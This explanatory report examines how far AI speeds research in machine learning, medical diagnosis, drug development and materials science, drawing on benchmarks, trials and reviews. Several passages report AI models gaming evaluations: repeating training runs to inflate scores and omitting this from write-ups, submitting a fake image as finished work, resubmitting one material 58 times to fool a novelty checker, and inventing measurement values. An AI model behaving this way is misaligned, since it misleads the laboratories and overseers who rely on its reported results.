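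In November, Epoch again reported on six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

In another Epoch test, InnovationEval, agents had to invent a new way to train language models that worked about as well as one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. The paper's method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on a specialised chip and no internet access.

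Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training slower. Comparing runs of similar length and counting only legitimate gains reduced this to 15 percent, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models also inflated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If runs of the same method typically vary by one point, the best of ten will score about a point and a half above the method's average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

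Newer models still didn't match the SDPO paper, though they had probably seen it in training. Fable 5.1 started to build the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Knowing the right idea wasn't enough, because the agent also had to judge whether the early failures came from the idea or from a fault in its own version.

Machine-learning experiments are a relatively easy case because they run on a computer, produce numbers automatically and can be repeated within hours. Biologists also have to deal with noise, but they get fewer repeats and their experiments can go wrong in more ways. However, InnovationEval has so far used only one paper, and SDPO may have been an unusually hard method to match.

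### Choosing the next test

AI's judgement looks better in medical diagnosis. Like a scientist, a doctor has several possible explanations and must pick tests that distinguish between them. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both asked questions and ordered tests.

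The doctor or AI starts with a short description of the patient. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the doctor or AI asks for it. In MAI-DxO, a language model plays a panel of doctors with different jobs. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

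The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes unusually hard ones. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 model, diagnosed 80 percent of them correctly, while the physicians averaged 20 percent. Its diagnostic costs were also about 20 percent lower than theirs. A version set up for maximum accuracy reached 85.5 percent.

The physicians had to work without search engines or other outside help. They were also generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist, so the comparison doesn't show that MAI-DxO beats the best human diagnosticians. But it is good evidence that AI can choose informative tests and revise its diagnosis as the results come in.

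That skill should help in a laboratory, particularly when there are a few clear hypotheses. But research is often less tidy than the study, where every patient had a condition doctors already knew about and had already been diagnosed. Test results also came back at once, and the tests' reliability is well understood. In research, the right explanation may not be among the hypotheses considered, as with Adam's apparent mistake about glutaminase.

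In November 2026, OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a test closer to laboratory work. Its 100 tasks cover interpreting raw experimental data and handling everyday laboratory science. A good score would be evidence that an AI can help more reliably in the laboratory, but not that it can choose what to study.

### Will the gap close?

This evidence may mean that taste will remain a weakness of AI. AI has improved fastest on tasks where it gets quick, clear feedback, and it gets very little of that on taste. A laboratory may learn only after five years that it chose the wrong question, and it seldom publishes a paper about the mistake. Consistent with this, the models in Epoch's first round of tests did worse on open-ended tasks that involve judgement than on clearly defined ones.

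The other reading is that people have underestimated AI's progress on many skills and are doing so again. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, says the best score rose from 2.5 to 16.1 percent in eight months. Part of the gain came from adding a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Owen and Bye likewise expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse on InnovationEval.

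When AI graded the index's projects, it overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold, although it ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake image of a 3D model, which a grader could catch only by opening the 3D model itself. An AI that can rank its ideas but overrates all of them could still decide which to test first, but it would be much less reliable at deciding when it had made a discovery.

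Epoch's scores may understate the progress, because dropping tasks that AI has mastered can keep scores low even as AI improves. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce acceptable charts on most first attempts, and it now partly automates that work.

The second reading looks more likely for judging results, because the mistakes are specific, people can identify them soon after they happen, and developers can train models to avoid them. The evidence on choosing questions is too thin to favour either reading. Developers could train a model on old papers to predict which lines of research later succeeded, but the published record leaves out most failures and makes questions that were merely fashionable look successful.

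For now, people can make up for AI's lack of taste in choosing questions more easily than for its poor judgement of results. One scientist can choose a question that keeps a thousand agents busy for months, but checking what the agents find takes much more work, and that work grows with every result.

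## Could AI-directed research bring new medicines within years?

Checking a result takes longest in medicine, because the final test is whether patients get better. Drugs that have worked only on cells in a dish, such as the ones Co-Scientist and Robin proposed, still need years of trials, and most drugs that enter trials fail. AI could help by designing drugs faster or designing ones that fail less often.

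### From target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a *target*, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that contributes to a disease. Researchers look for a compound that acts on the target, make and test many versions of it, and pick one as their candidate. After laboratory and animal tests, the candidate goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests its effectiveness in a larger group. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether to approve it.

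*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the length, cost and success rate of each stage from data for 2000 to 2018. The times below run from the start of one stage to the start of the next, because stages can overlap. The costs are in 2018 dollars and don't include failed drugs.

| Stage | Time | Cost | Drugs that pass | What sets the pace |
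|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 months | $12 million | 68% | Partly design, which AI can speed up, and partly animals |
| Phase 1 (about 50 people per trial) | 17 months | $7 million | 60% | How bodies process the drug, and how soon side effects appear |
| Phase 2 (about 235 people) | 27 months | $21 million | 36% | Finding patients, and how fast the disease changes |
| Phase 3 (about 630 people) | 26 months | $89 million | 66% | The same, with more patients |
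| FDA review | 16 months | $3 million | 88% | Paperwork and expert judgement |

The whole process takes 9.8 years, 7.2 of them after the first human trial begins. The average cost per drug is $173 million, including studies after approval. Adding the cost of failed drugs raises this to $516 million, and then adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere raises it to $879 million.

Success rates have since fallen. In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, Chancellor (2024) analysed nearly 11,000 drug programmes from 2014 to 2023 and found that only 6.7 percent of drugs entering phase 1 could be expected to reach the market, down from 10.4 percent in a 2014 analysis. Companies therefore need about 15 candidates for each approval, up from about ten. This is part of a long decline in the number of new drugs per dollar of research, which people in the industry call Eroom's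 law ("Moore" spelled backwards, because computer chips improved instead).

Some of the recent fall may be deliberate. Companies increasingly use phase 1 to look for early signs that a drug works, so they can drop weak drugs before paying for larger trials. Chancellor also suggests that companies developed the easier drugs first and may now be taking on harder diseases.

Trials aren't getting faster either. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. The gaps between trials grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Better planning could shorten enrolment and the gaps between trials, since neither involves waiting for a drug to act.

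### Faster design or fewer failures?

Even if AI could find a target and design a candidate instantly, a new medicine would still take years if trials stayed as they are. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* puts the industry average at 2.5 to 4 years from the start of a project to a candidate, and the company's own average at 13 months. Some of this time probably overlaps with the first stage in the table. Even with no overlap, and with AI also eliminating the animal tests, a project that would have taken up to 13.8 years would still take 7.2, or about ten if trials were as slow as they were in 2025.

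Amodei's forecast covers the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. A drug that AI designed on the first day would reach patients near the end of that period or later, and only if the first attempt succeeded.

Failed attempts take a lot of time. Based on the times in the table, a drug that fails at the end of phase 2 has spent more than three and a half years in human trials. Suppose it takes three attempts to find a drug for a disease, each starting only when the last one fails, and the first two fail at the end of phase 2. The next table compares this with succeeding on the first attempt.

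| | Third attempt succeeds | First attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Work before trials takes as long as it does now | 22.3 years | 9.8 years |
| Work before trials takes no time | 14.5 years | 7.2 years |

Instant design saves 7.8 years in the first column, but succeeding at the first attempt saves 12.5 years, even if design takes as long as it does now. Companies can shorten the wait by testing several drugs at once, though they then can't use what they learn from one drug's failure to design the others.

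Higher success rates also produce more drugs from the same number of early trials. At Chancellor's rates, 1,000 candidates entering phase 1 lead to 67 approvals. If AI doubled the phase 2 success rate, from 28 to 56 percent, the same candidates would lead to 134 approvals. Designing twice as many candidates would also double approvals, but it would require twice as many volunteers for phases 1 and 2. Either approach would double the number of drugs reaching phase 3. Each of those drugs is tested on an average of about 1,900 patients across three trials, so phase 3 would need another 250,000 people.

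### Rentosertib

Rentosertib has advanced further in testing than any other drug from generative AI. It is Insilico's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease with no known cause in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Insilico's software identified a protein called TNIK as a target by combining data from scarred tissue with a score for relevance to ageing. Other AI software then generated molecules to fit the protein. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the molecules had to form hydrogen bonds with one part of the protein and fill a deep pocket in it with a water-repelling group.

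The early work was fast. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that Insilico had a drug candidate after 18 months and finished the first human tests 30 months after starting to look for a target. In the phase 2a trial in China, 71 patients then received one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks.

| Daily treatment | Patients | Had any adverse event | Had a serious adverse event |
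|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out. This normally declines as the disease gets worse. In patients taking 60 mg once a day, it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). In the placebo group, it fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres (95 percent confidence interval for the change −116.1 to 75.6).

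The difference, calculated roughly from these intervals, is about 119 millilitres, with a range from slightly below zero to about 245. It could still be due to chance, especially since 60 mg was one of three doses. The results on quality of life were largely inconclusive, although patients on 60 mg reported that their coughing improved.

There were also signs of possible harm. The physician Griffin (2026) notes in a November newsletter that seven participants stopped treatment because of liver problems. Three patients on the highest dose went into hospital when their fibrosis suddenly worsened, while the placebo group had one milder episode. These numbers are too small to show whether rentosertib was responsible.

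In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in a larger, phase 3 trial. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) describes a plan to give 320 patients at 47 centres in China rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks and compare how fast their lung capacity declines. If enrolment takes the industry's average time, the last patient will finish around the start of 2029. About 55 percent of drugs in phase 3 succeed, but respiratory drugs have the lowest overall success rate of any field in Chancellor's data.

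Another drug for the same disease shows why a year-long trial is useful. Bristol Myers Squibb tested admilparant for 52 weeks in about 1,255 patients, roughly four times as many as Insilico plans to enrol. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that 60 mg twice a day significantly improved lung capacity compared with placebo, but the result for 120 mg was not statistically significant. Since even a trial of that size can leave doubts about one of its doses, a 12-week trial in 18 patients can't establish much.

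### Other AI-designed drugs

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, which is due an FDA decision in early 2027. But whether AI discovered it is disputed, because its developer, Nimbus, used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. There is no agreed threshold for how much of the work AI must do for a drug to count as AI-discovered. AI may find the target, design the molecule, predict how the drug will behave, or do all three.

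Isomorphic Labs, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind founded to design drugs with AI, has not yet begun human trials. In November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding, reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology, and said it was moving its first programmes towards trials. Earlier in the year, the company said its design software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how proteins and drug-like molecules fit together. Even a drug that fits its target protein well will fail if blocking that protein doesn't help patients.

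Some drug candidates found using AI have already failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, gives the example of VRG50635, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI. It got no further than an early trial.

An early analysis found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-designed drugs passed phase 1 trials, compared with a historical average of 40 to 65 percent. About 40 percent passed phase 2, a typical rate. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, says the analysis covered 75 molecules that had entered trials since 2015.

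*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, another 2026 review, offers a plausible explanation for the difference. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems good at designing molecules that the body tolerates and absorbs well. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target treats the disease, which depends on biology that a better molecule can't change. Critics add that most AI programmes chose familiar targets and low-risk chemistry, which would raise phase 1 success even if AI were no better at designing molecules.

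More recent data show a smaller advantage. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, says that programmes using AI at small drug companies passed phase 1 trials 75 percent of the time over the latest three years, well above the rate for similar programmes without AI. In phase 2 they did no better than the others, and too few had finished phase 3 to judge. The sample was small, and success rates for the industry as a whole didn't change.

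Even an advantage limited to phase 1 would be useful. If every drug passed phase 1 at the 75 percent rate and later success rates stayed the same, 1,000 candidates would lead to about 106 approvals instead of 67. But the whole industry's phase 1 success rate was above 75 percent in 2006–08, when companies used the phase mainly to check safety. A high rate can mean that the drugs are good or that companies are slow to drop bad ones, so phase 2 is a better test of whether AI understands disease. Most of the programmes in Roland's data used AI to design a molecule, usually for a known target, and fewer used it to find the target. The phase 2 results are therefore weak evidence of what AI could do if it chose the targets.

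### Are trials slow because drugs barely work?

Amodei argues that better drugs would speed up trials because they would need less testing. He accepts that bureaucracy causes delays, but thinks much of the slowness comes from evaluating drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so it takes a huge study to show that the benefit is real and worth the harm.

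The statistics support him. Suppose half of patients with a disease die within a year. A trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that reduces this to 45 percent. If the drug reduces it to 10 percent, about 20 in each group are enough. A company can enrol 40 people much faster than 3,000, and regulators have quicker routes for drugs with large effects.

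He bases his estimate of about a year per attempt on the example of the mRNA vaccines for Covid, which regulators cleared in nine months and, he argues, could have cleared in about two.

The Covid vaccines show that a new kind of medicine can get through trials in under a year, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Covid was spreading so fast that enough unvaccinated volunteers caught it within months for researchers to compare the groups. Even so, the trials needed tens of thousands of people, because most volunteers in either group didn't get ill in that time. An equally effective vaccine against a rare or slow disease would need a much longer trial.

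Teslo makes the related objection that a drug with a high chance of success can still take years to test. Researchers can test drugs for osteoporosis, which weakens bones, in rats whose ovaries they have removed, for example. The results predict human responses so well that 83.7 percent of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8 percent. Yet Teslo found only two osteoporosis drugs in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, which are infrequent and unpredictable, a company typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

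A much better drug would reduce the number of people a trial needs, but by less than in the example above. If 2 percent of the untreated group break a bone during the trial, even a drug that prevents every fracture can lower the rate by only 2 percentage points. Researchers also want to know whether the benefit lasts, which takes years to find out.

The problem is worse for diseases that develop over decades. McCarty gives Alzheimer's as an example, and Amodei expects AI to find ways to prevent it. Someone who takes a preventive drug at 60 might not have developed symptoms until 75 even without it. Ageing is the extreme case, because directly testing whether a drug doubles lifespan would take longer than the period Amodei's forecast covers.

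His argument is therefore strongest for diseases that quickly kill or disable patients, and for treatments that produce a visible recovery. Large effects can remove most of the enrolment time in such cases, but the outcome of a slow disease still takes just as long to appear.

### How could trials be faster?

Researchers can shorten trials by measuring a *surrogate endpoint*, something that changes earlier than the outcome patients care about. An osteoporosis trial, for example, could measure bone density instead of fractures. It took 12 years to qualify bone density for this use, which Teslo blames on scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process, not on a lack of scientific understanding. AI could help find surrogate endpoints, but companies would still have to share data and regulators would have to accept the new endpoints.

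Faster endpoints also affect which diseases attract investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study comparing blood cancers with solid tumours. Surrogate endpoints support about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers but only about half for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research spending. If AI produced thousands of promising drugs tomorrow, companies would probably test those with quick endpoints first.

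Amodei thinks the most important need in ageing research may be a reliable biological marker that a drug can't improve without also slowing ageing. Rentosertib shows how hard it is to find one. Griffin describes a September 2026 analysis of blood proteins from the drug's phase 2a trial. Six "ageing clocks" estimated that treated patients had become biologically younger, but lung disease can change the same proteins, so the analysis couldn't distinguish slower ageing from healthier lungs.

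Companies can also shorten the gaps between trials. Treatment lasts 12 weeks in rentosertib's phase 2a trial and 52 weeks in its phase 3 trial, about 15 months in total. At least another 15 months passed between the publication of the phase 2a results and the first phase 3 dose. That wait wasn't biologically necessary, although companies need some time to study the results, raise money and agree on a new trial.

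Platform trials remove some of these gaps by testing several drugs within one continuing study. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses an ALS platform trial as a model. In this model, a combined phase 2 and 3 trial takes 37 months (about 3.1 years), compared with a typical 6.7 years for the two phases in sequence. Sertkaya and colleagues' data give shorter times for the separate phases. With those times, combining the phases would cut the path from first human trial to approval from 7.2 years to about 5.8.

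Regulators could also let small trials start sooner. In Australia, most early trials need approval from an ethics committee, which also reviews the science, and the company then only has to notify the regulator. In the United States, a phase 1 trial normally requires an application to the FDA as well as an ethics review. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian trial sites can begin dosing patients about twice as fast. She wants the United States to adopt a similar system for most ordinary drugs but let the FDA keep the power to stop a trial.

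Amodei also hopes that AI will develop better animal and cell models, or even simulations, so that fewer drugs fail in people. This could be the most valuable improvement, because failed attempts waste so much time. But it is hard to know which models to trust. For example, the EZH2 drugs reduced liver fibrosis in mice but not in organoids, and only a trial in patients could show which result was misleading.

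Small, early trials are useful even when the drug fails, because they produce human data researchers can use to correct their models. Today, AI systems for drug development learn mostly from data on cells and animals. Teslo argues that they won't predict with near certainty what works in people until they have much more human data, and collecting it means running more trials.

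## Could AI bring new materials and cheaper manufacturing?

New alloys and battery materials don't need clinical trials, so AI might bring them into use much sooner than new drugs. But most of the materials AI has predicted have not been made. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in materials research, reports millions of predicted stable crystal structures, of which laboratories had produced only several hundred. A crystal made in a laboratory still needs much more development before it becomes a product.

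| Stage | What people need to find out | What AI contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Would the crystal hold together or turn into something else? | Does most of the work |
| Synthesis | Which ingredients and heating steps produce it? | Suggests recipes, many of which fail |
| Identification | Is the sample really the predicted crystal? | Reads the measurements, with some serious mistakes |
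| Properties | Does it conduct, insulate or resist heat as hoped? | Narrows the list by simulation before laboratory tests |
| Scale-up | Can a plant make tonnes of it at a steady quality and a reasonable price? | Helps with design and settings |
| Qualification | Will it last and stay safe inside the product? | Helps plan and analyse tests, which still take time |

To predict whether a crystal is stable, a program estimates its energy and compares it with that of every mixture of other compounds that has the same elements in the same proportions. If some mixture has lower energy, the crystal tends to turn into that mixture. If none does, the crystal is on the *convex hull*. The test is useful but imperfect. Diamond fails it because graphite has slightly lower energy, yet diamond lasts for billions of years. Other crystals pass but are still very hard to make, because the ingredients form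 other compounds first.

### GNoME and the A-Lab

In late 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its AI system GNoME had predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals. The main database of known inorganic crystals had about 200,000 entries, according to *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

At the same time, a Berkeley group reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. It had chosen the targets from a public database, the Materials Project, and checked them against DeepMind's predictions. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how the laboratory worked:

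1. A model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients for each target, based on similar known materials. A second model chose the temperature.
2. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays.
3. Other models used the X-ray pattern to work out which compounds the sample contained.
4. If less than half of the sample was the target, an algorithm used the results so far to propose a different recipe.

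The last step worked well for a calcium iron phosphate. The first route produced two intermediate compounds that released very little energy when forming the target, so the reaction stalled. The algorithm found a route through another intermediate that released almost ten times as much energy, and the yield rose by about 70 percent.

Recipes based on published ones produced 30 of the 36 compounds in the corrected results, with no need for such cleverness. Only 30 percent of the 353 recipes produced their target. In 11 of the 17 clear failures, the reaction was too slow. The researchers rescued two of these by regrinding the samples by hand and heating them to a higher temperature, which the algorithm could not request.

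### Were the compounds new?

The chemists who re-examined the A-Lab's data concluded that none of its compounds were new. Much of their criticism concerns *disorder*. For example, sodium chloride (table salt) and potassium chloride can form a mixed crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms occupy the same kind of site at random. A computer model normally has to put each element in a fixed position, because it can't place two-thirds of a sodium atom at a site. The result looks like a new, ordered compound, but the real material is a random mixture that chemists already know.

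X-rays can often distinguish the two, because an ordered crystal may produce extra lines in the pattern. But if the elements have similar numbers of electrons, the patterns can be almost identical. Leeman and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the A-Lab's reported successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals. They also found that the automated analysis often accepted a poor match or missed a mixture of known compounds that would fit the pattern better.

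A later study, *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026), supports the point about disorder. Of 35 GNoME crystals that the A-Lab reported making, 22 had a disordered relative that other scientists had already reported. The study's software found 16 of the relatives that Leeman and colleagues had identified, so a program could have run this check before the robots started.

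The Berkeley group replied in 2026 with *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, with the other four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had mistakenly been included in the training data. The corrected result is 36 compounds from 57 targets.

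The two sides still count successes differently, because the Berkeley group includes partly disordered versions of a target. That standard is reasonable for testing whether a robot can make roughly the material that was predicted, but poor for counting discoveries. The A-Lab showed that software and robots can plan, run and revise solid-state chemistry experiments for more than two weeks, but it provides almost no evidence that they can find new materials.

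*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey of AI in physical laboratories, reports that the materials scientists Cheetham and Seshadri separately criticized GNoME, finding little evidence that its predicted crystals were at once novel, credible and useful.

### How often do predictions come true?

A team at the University of Florida tested 34 predictions from three large databases (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*). The team melted the elements together with an electric arc, which is quick and cheap, then heated some of the samples for a week at 1,000°C.

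| What formed | Targets |
|---|---|
| A predicted ordered crystal | 6 |
| A different ordered crystal with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered crystal | 11 |
| A mixture of other compounds | 11 |
| Something else that the team couldn't fully identify | 4 |

Only three of the six correctly predicted compounds had never been reported before. Two were already known, and the sixth was a new composition of a known type of crystal. The team found the papers on the known compounds only in a later, more thorough search, partly because a database had labelled one of the compounds "theoretical".

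Other tests have had very different results. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one earlier search in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed as expected and another in which none of 15 did. The successful search stayed within one chemical family whose stable compounds chemists already understood well. That choice seems to reflect research taste, although a single example can't prove it. In a third test, *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports making seven of 16 targets, but a check of databases and papers showed that most were already known.

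Better filters could prevent a lot of wasted work. For each of the Florida targets, a separate model estimated the chance of disorder from the chemical formula alone. The six targets that formed as predicted all had an estimated chance of 20 percent or less. But many other low-risk targets failed, usually because other compounds formed instead.

Even a low success rate could produce many new compounds. Each of the large databases lists roughly 100,000 predicted stable compounds. If three in 34 were new and formed as predicted, each database would yield about 9,000 new compounds. With so few tests, the true figure could be between about 2,000 and 24,000. The Florida team also picked targets that suited its method, so the rate may not apply to the other predicted compounds.

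At the A-Lab's pace, one laboratory would need about 80 years to try 100,000 targets, while a hundred laboratories would need less than a year. This part of materials research fits Amodei's argument quite well because the experiments are short and mostly independent. But AI has already made candidates plentiful, so producing more would add little. The limits are now choosing which candidates to make, finding a recipe and checking what came out.

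### Can language models find a recipe?

Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* shows the same shift in LLMs. The start-up asked seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, to find new insulating materials for computer chips. Stacking memory on top of processors would save energy, but today's insulators trap too much heat. Each new material had to insulate electrically, conduct heat well and be strong enough, and the models also had to propose a way to make it.

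In simulations, the models found more than 500 new materials that met the requirements, but only one came with a plausible recipe. An LLM graded the recipes using criteria that specialists had written, and the specialists checked its grading. The LLM judged 81 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's recipes to be critically flawed, along with 96 percent of Claude Opus 5's and all of Kimi K3's. Discovered Materials is now trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe.

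These models are no longer the newest, and AI may be able to learn recipes. But published papers leave out most failures, and AI can't learn by trial and error as quickly as it does in mathematics, because an experiment on a thin film takes hours and often costs hundreds of dollars.

The models also cheated. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating units, which the novelty checker accepted as different crystals. In another, it submitted 15 invented values for heat conduction. The model's own count of discoveries would have badly misled a laboratory that relied on it.

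### Laboratories that language models help to run

Periodic Labs is the most prominent company trying to combine LLMs, simulations and a materials laboratory. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on GNoME and the A-Lab. Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025) quotes the company's launch statement, which says that autonomous laboratories produce "valuable negative results which are seldom published". One of the company's goals is to find a superconductor (a material that carries electricity without resistance) that works at higher temperatures than existing ones.

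In September 2026, the company released its first model, Neon, trained on its own laboratory data to interpret X-ray patterns. Neon beat GPT-6 Astra on the company's benchmark, according to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese article about an interview with Fedus. Interpreting X-ray patterns is a sensible place to start, since misreading them caused much of the trouble at the A-Lab. The result is an advance in identifying materials, but not yet a new material.

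Fedus also said that soon after the company set up a small laboratory, its scientists had more data than they could understand and asked for help. If that is common, better analysis could speed up materials research even without faster experiments. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an "AI scientist"* describes a chipmaker with overheating problems that was using Periodic's agents to help its engineers interpret experiments and test solutions.

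Other projects have automated more specific tasks. *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (Poltorak, 2026) describes an agent from Arun Bansil's team at Northeastern University that sets up and runs X-ray experiments, changing its approach as results come in. The scientists still handle the big questions. PoLARIS, a self-driving laboratory at North Carolina State University, searches combinations of ingredients, temperatures and reaction conditions for tiny light-emitting crystals. Their brightness, like the glow of GPT-5's test protein, is quick to measure. StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* reports that PoLARIS took 12 hours to find brighter crystals that contain no lead.

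A project at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California will try to connect AI reasoning directly to experiments on catalysts, substances that speed up chemical reactions without being used up. It aims to understand and design catalysts for producing energy and chemicals. SLAC (2026) announced the award on 8 October 2026, and the work has only begun and has produced no results yet. Caltech's *DOE Funds AI-Driven Catalyst Discovery Project as Part of Genesis Mission* (2026) describes Caltech's catalyst project as building on research from the Liquid Sunlight Alliance, which aims to develop new fuels and valuable chemicals.

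SLAC's award was one of 18 in a round of the US government's Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the value of the 12 larger awards at $159 million. One of those 12 supports a project led by the University of Illinois that will use AI to design more efficient ways to extract rare-earth elements.

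### A study that should carry no weight

None of these projects measures how much AI helps a company's materials scientists overall. A November 2024 preprint by an economics doctoral student at MIT seemed to measure this. It described a large company that had given an AI tool to more than 1,000 scientists in random order. The scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents.

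In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. Readers can't treat the 44 percent as even a rough or optimistic estimate, as they might with a figure from a small or biased study, because data that nobody can vouch for provides no information. MIT's decision isn't evidence that AI doesn't help, so the question is as open as it was before the preprint appeared.

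### From grams to tonnes

The A-Lab makes several grams of a powder at a time, enough to test it in a small device. A factory may need tonnes, and a recipe that works in a small crucible can fail in a large furnace. A container ten times as wide in every direction holds 1,000 times as much but has only 100 times the surface area. Each litre then has a tenth as much surface through which to lose heat, so a reaction that was easy to control on the bench may overheat. Heat also takes about 100 times as long to spread through a solid that is ten times as thick.

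Even a small change of scale can affect results. GPT-5's protein recipes, for example, gave different yields in small tubes than in tiny wells.

Companies build pilot plants, small versions of the planned factory, to find such problems before they pay for the full-sized one. Some problems appear only after months of operation. For example, a laboratory usually starts each experiment with fresh solvent, but a factory reuses its solvent to save money. If each use adds 0.1 percent of an impurity and nothing removes it, the solvent will be about 10 percent impurity after 100 uses. Experiments with fresh solvent would not reveal this buildup, even if a laboratory ran a thousand of them in parallel.

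AI could help engineers predict these effects, choose better sensors and notice faults sooner. It could also reject materials that need rare ingredients or impractical temperatures before anyone builds a pilot plant. But a pilot plant still has to run long enough to show whether its output stays consistent. If the output varies, the engineers have to change the equipment and run the plant again.

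### Why qualification takes years

Before a manufacturer puts a new material in an aircraft, a battery or a power station, it needs evidence that the material will last. An alloy for a power station may have to withstand heat and stress for 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years. Regulators and customers may also want samples from several production batches, because one excellent sample doesn't show that the factory can make the material consistently.

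Engineers usually test a material under harsher conditions and calculate how long it would last in normal use, rather than waiting out its whole lifetime. As a rough rule, many chemical reactions go twice as fast with each 10°C rise in temperature. At 40°C above normal, a material would then age 16 times as fast, so a 15-month test would cover 20 years of ageing.

The calculation holds only if the material fails in the same way at both temperatures. A plastic that slowly turns brittle at room temperature might melt in the test. AI could shorten qualification by finding early signs of damage that reliably predict later failure. Researchers would need long-term data to validate these signs, as they do for surrogate endpoints in drug trials.

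A material also has to work with the other parts of a device. A battery material that performs well alone may react with the liquid around it, so the manufacturer has to test the whole battery. Changing one component can mean repeating some of those tests. But a coating for a cheap lamp needs far less evidence than the material in a turbine blade, so AI-designed materials will probably reach less demanding products first.

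### Better processes and new factories

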